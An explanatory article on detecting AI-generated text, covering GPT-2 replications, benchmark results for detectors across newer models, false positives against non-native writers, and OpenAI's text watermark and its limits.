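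Two master's students at Brown University came much closer in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. They adapted Grover's code, got results similar to GPT-2's on most of their tests, and released the weights. Like the Grover team, they argued that large language models were the best way to counter generated text. In September, Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the company's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

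The smaller GPT-2 models later became easy to build. In May 2024, Willison (2024) described a way to train the 124-million-parameter version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

A content-based detector may still work on a close copy of a model, because detectors transfer fairly well between models of similar size and training data, but a watermark detector won't work if the copy adds no watermark. As Srinivasan points out, a text that none of the tools a user has tried can identify could still come from a model they don't cover. The shared service that Knott and colleagues proposed would also wrongly flag more human texts as it added detectors. If it combined 20 detectors that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2%.

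Srinivasan replies that detection can be worthwhile without covering everything. Evading detection takes some skill, so tools for the most popular models could still identify most AI-generated content. That would help a search engine filter out bulk machine text, but it would be less useful against the propagandists OpenAI worried about in 2019, who can choose a model that no detector covers.

### Machine-made text that isn't harmful

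Even a perfect detector would only establish where a text came from. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could also separate true machine-generated text from false. They further trained the largest Grover detector for each task.

In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and annotators marked each sensible answer as true or false. In another, the researchers reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing "not" or "no". GPT-2 chose plausible places for the additions. For comparison, they tested whether the detector could tell machine text from human text.

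| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell full GPT-2 texts from human ones | 94% |
| Spot an article with one machine-written sentence | 95% |
| Tell false Grover answers from true ones | 71% |
| Spot an article with two changes | 53% |
| Spot an article with ten changes | 65% |

The detector's 71% accuracy is less impressive given that a simple classifier that saw only the length of the answer reached 56%, since longer answers had more room for a mistake. The detector's accuracy also fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words. On a combined measure of missed and mistaken flags, where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.71, a volunteer judging the answers from the text alone scored 0.68, and another volunteer who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. This suggests that looking things up helps more, but the comparison had only one person in each condition and about 100 examples.

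People often write differently when they lie, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its statements are true or false. If honest and dishonest writers use the same model, evidence of machine origin doesn't distinguish them. The base-rate objection weakens as machine text becomes more common, because a larger share of flags will be right, but each correct flag will also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

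Sometimes, though, the origin of a text matters. A teacher may want to know whether a student wrote an essay even if every sentence in it is true, and a platform may ban automated accounts regardless of what they post. Schuster and colleagues themselves found that the detector worked well at catching machine-generated text passed off as human writing. For misinformation, they recommended checking facts and using evidence outside the text, such as who shares an article and how it spreads.

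OpenAI also concluded that its detector needed support from human judgment, public education and metadata about account activity. Platforms already used such metadata against human spammers, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the generated text. Human judgment is useful partly because people and detectors make different mistakes. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Ippolito and colleagues in which people had the most trouble identifying text generated with top-k sampling, which is usually the easiest kind to detect automatically.

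The case for public education came from OpenAI's partners at Cornell University. They found that many readers who noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's news stories explained them away because the stories seemed plausible. Solaiman and colleagues expected that detecting language models in schools might require more careful records of how students produce their work.

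## How well the detectors held up

### Detecting newer generators

OpenAI's 2019 tests had already shown that its detectors lost accuracy on larger generators and unfamiliar sampling methods. Later generators differed from GPT-2 far more than its four sizes differed from one another. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affected detection. They collected about 15,000 human texts of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poems and research abstracts, and had 11 language models write texts with the same titles. They then ran 12 detectors, including both sizes of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, on the texts.

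To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers aimed to set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts. The table shows what share of the machine text five of the detectors then caught. GPTZero and Originality are commercial services, and Binoculars is a free tool.

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, large | 96.3% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 56.7% |
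| OpenAI RoBERTa, base | 84.0% | 74.7% | 65.4% | 42.4% | 59.1% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 79.6% |

OpenAI's large detector still worked on GPT-2 text five years after its release, but it missed two-thirds of GPT-4's. The base version was worse on GPT-2 and better on the three later models, perhaps because the larger network had fitted the patterns in GPT-2's text more closely. GPTZero caught nearly all of GPT-4's text but little of GPT-2's. Dugan and colleagues concluded that detectors do best on the generators and subjects in their training data.

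Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that needs no labelled examples, is a partial exception. OpenAI's zero-shot detector had done worse than a method based on word counts, but Binoculars caught 92% of GPT-4's text. This weakens the argument that defenders need samples from every new generator. But on news articles, Binoculars' detection rate ranged from 100% for GPT-4 to 0.1% for a model from the French company Mistral that used different sampling settings.

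Gao and colleagues (2023) had reported a much better result for OpenAI's detector on ChatGPT. They took 50 abstracts from medical journals, had ChatGPT write another 50, and found that the detector separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.94. The two results can both be right, because Gao and colleagues tested a few texts in one formal genre, while the 53.7% in the table is an average over eight kinds of writing. The studies also used different measures. AUROC describes how well a detector ranks machine texts above human ones, whereas Dugan and colleagues counted the machine texts that scored above a threshold they had set using all eight kinds of human writing.

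Current commercial detectors do much better on current models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The passages came from six genres, including novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. Across all 24 combinations of genre and model, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality and 0.960 for GPTZero. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages.

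They also tested an open-source RoBERTa model trained, like OpenAI's own detector, on GPT-2's published output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. In seven of the 24 combinations it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to score human passages as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, declared no conflicts of interest. Two centres at the university and a research programme at Google, which makes Gemini, funded their work. Independent tests like theirs are important because vendors often base their claims on private data. For instance, Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported 99% accuracy for the company's classifier and said that no competitor reached 95%.

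The models in the 2025 test are no longer the newest, but the result seems to hold for newer ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts from RAID and every text from a set of newer models. RAID is public, though, so either company could have trained on those human texts.

None of these tests is large enough to show that a detector reaches the 99.9% accuracy OpenAI thought necessary in 2019. A detector that made no mistakes on the 1,692 longer human passages in Jabarian and Imas's collection could still have a false positive rate of nearly 0.2%.

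The detectors also agree less on real publications than their test scores would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-made and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the articles labelled human, but it also labelled 108 of the other 500 as human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. One possible explanation is that journalists mix their own writing with a model's, while most tests use texts that are entirely one or the other.

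### False accusations

The RAID researchers chose the 5% false positive rate, but people who download a detector usually keep its default threshold. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reprints the RAID figures for open detectors at several fixed thresholds. At 0.5, where a text counts as more likely machine-written than human-written, OpenAI's large detector wrongly flagged 2.9% of human texts and the base version 6.6%. Binoculars flagged none, while an automated version of the reading aid GLTR flagged 99.3%.

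Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the large detector's false positive rate to 0.25%. But this threshold is stricter than the one in the table above, so the detector would catch less than a third of GPT-4's text.

Detectors can also wrongly flag some writers' work much more often than average. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays on average, and nearly 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors rarely flagged native speakers' essays, according to the summary in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was one of the seven.

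The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language use simpler sentences and a smaller range of words, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict. Many detectors treat predictable text as machine-made. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its detector made significantly more mistakes on non-native writers than on native writers only when texts were shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

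Later research supports part of this account. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen detectors flagged essays by learners of English more often than other essays. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech write less predictable text than native speakers do, the reverse of the pattern in English. A detector that looks for predictable text would therefore be more likely to wrongly flag native speakers of Czech than non-native speakers.

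The effect of language skill is also hard to separate from other differences between groups of writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that subject matter, the conventions of a discipline and personal habits could all raise a non-native writer's score. It therefore compares original and edited versions of the same person's text, so that only the polish of the language changes.

Li and Wan tried to separate these influences statistically. They used 5,138 essays by 2,569 people from a collection of learners' English in Asia, and had 12 language models write essays in the role of each person. A writer's proficiency and language environment affected the accuracy of nearly every detector, even after they controlled for sex and academic field. However, their measure of accuracy combines human and machine-written essays, and there were 12 times as many machine-written ones. The differences could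 therefore come largely from machine-written essays that the detectors missed. The sample also included only 73 native speakers.

For commercial detectors, the best evidence on false positives comes from writing that predates ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram flagged between 0% and 1.3% of 306 scientific texts from 2013 to 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* also reports a low false positive rate, but that rate includes only texts the detectors labelled "AI", not those they labelled "mixed". When the researchers included GPTZero's mixed labels and less confident verdicts, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose a lot when they included mixed labels. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the chance of at least one false positive was higher per applicant than per essay.

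Schools and universities that act on a "mixed" result therefore can't rely on the low error rates that vendors and researchers report for the "AI" label. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors for discipline.

Experienced users of language models may be a useful check. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also cites Russell and colleagues (2025), who had five daily users judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Together the five made one mistake, fewer than most detectors made. But a school would need several experienced judges for each disputed essay.

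### OpenAI's later tools

OpenAI released another content-based detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own figures, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written text in a difficult set of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. Having built the generator evidently did not help the company much in judging text from its words alone. GPTZero and Pangram, detectors from outside companies, later did far better in tests.

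A watermark is different because only the developer can build it into the service. By 2024 OpenAI had developed one for text but was withholding it. A spokesperson called the method technically promising but worried that people would get around it and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers.

The company changed course after the European marking requirement took effect. In October 2026 it announced textGrain, a watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU. Business customers anywhere can also turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's programming interface, where it is off by default.

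According to OpenAI, textGrain watermarks text by making several altered sets of the model's next-token probabilities at each step, each favouring different tokens according to a secret key. The sets average out to the model's original probabilities. It then uses the key to select one set, and the model picks a token at random using those probabilities.

Suppose "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%. One set might give "big" 70% and "large" 30%, and another might do the reverse, so a reader would see both words equally often. A detector with the key can identify the word each set favoured. Over 100 such choices, it would find that word about 70 times in watermarked text and about 50 times in other text. But if the model is 99% sure of the next word, the sets can barely differ. Code, mathematical answers and quotations therefore carry little of the signal.

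This design should avoid the bias that Liang and colleagues found. Someone writing without the model doesn't know the key, so their words should match its pattern only by chance, however simple or predictable their style. But a non-native speaker who asks ChatGPT to correct an essay may well get a watermarked text back, and the detector can't distinguish an essay the model wrote from one it edited.

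The watermark also misses a lot of text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in OpenAI's testing, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. In another OpenAI test, with 500 prompts on varied topics in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the detection rate ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the signal for languages where it is weak. Like most content-based detectors, this one is less reliable when someone has altered the text.

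Outside researchers have started to examine the method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared it mathematically with earlier watermarks, including one called Gumbel-max, in which the key completely determines each token. Let *n* be the number of tokens in a text and Δ the probability that the next token is not the model's first choice. For unedited text, and with a fixed number of probability sets, they showed that:

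- textGrain is detectable in long texts if Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*
- Gumbel-max is detectable if Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*

At 10,000 tokens, these limits are about 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constant factors. Most prose is probably much less predictable than either limit, so the difference between them should matter mainly for predictable text such as code. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced the weakness to the fixed number of probability sets and showed that using more sets as the text grows can make detection easier.

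A drawback of Gumbel-max is that it tends to produce the same answer whenever someone repeats a prompt. *TextSeal2* (2026), by the developers of a rival watermark, compares several methods at the same level of variety in the answers. In that comparison, textGrain caught the most text but slowed generation. According to the same paper, Google and Anthropic also watermark text from Gemini and Claude.

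In published tests, Pangram catches more of OpenAI's text than OpenAI's own watermark detector does, but the tests used different texts and lengths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A watermark provides a different kind of evidence, because it points to a particular company's tools and its false positive rate doesn't depend on how closely human writing resembles a model's. That advantage may grow if generators come to write more like people.

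But most people, such as a teacher checking a student's essay, can't use the textGrain detector. OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study the technology. Rijo reports that the company kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations".

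OpenAI is more open with images and audio. In 2024 it began attaching signed metadata to DALL-E 3 images. In May 2026 it added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and previewed a public tool for checking images. Anyone can now upload an image, audio file or PDF to look for these signals. Taking a screenshot or converting a file can remove the metadata, but the watermark may survive. If the tool finds nothing, the file could still have come from OpenAI.

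The guide to these signals covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and other supported tools. It doesn't mention gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. As with GPT-2, and unlike ChatGPT, anyone can download these models and choose how to sample from them. OpenAI plans to open-source textGrain, which could let people who run such models add a watermark voluntarily.
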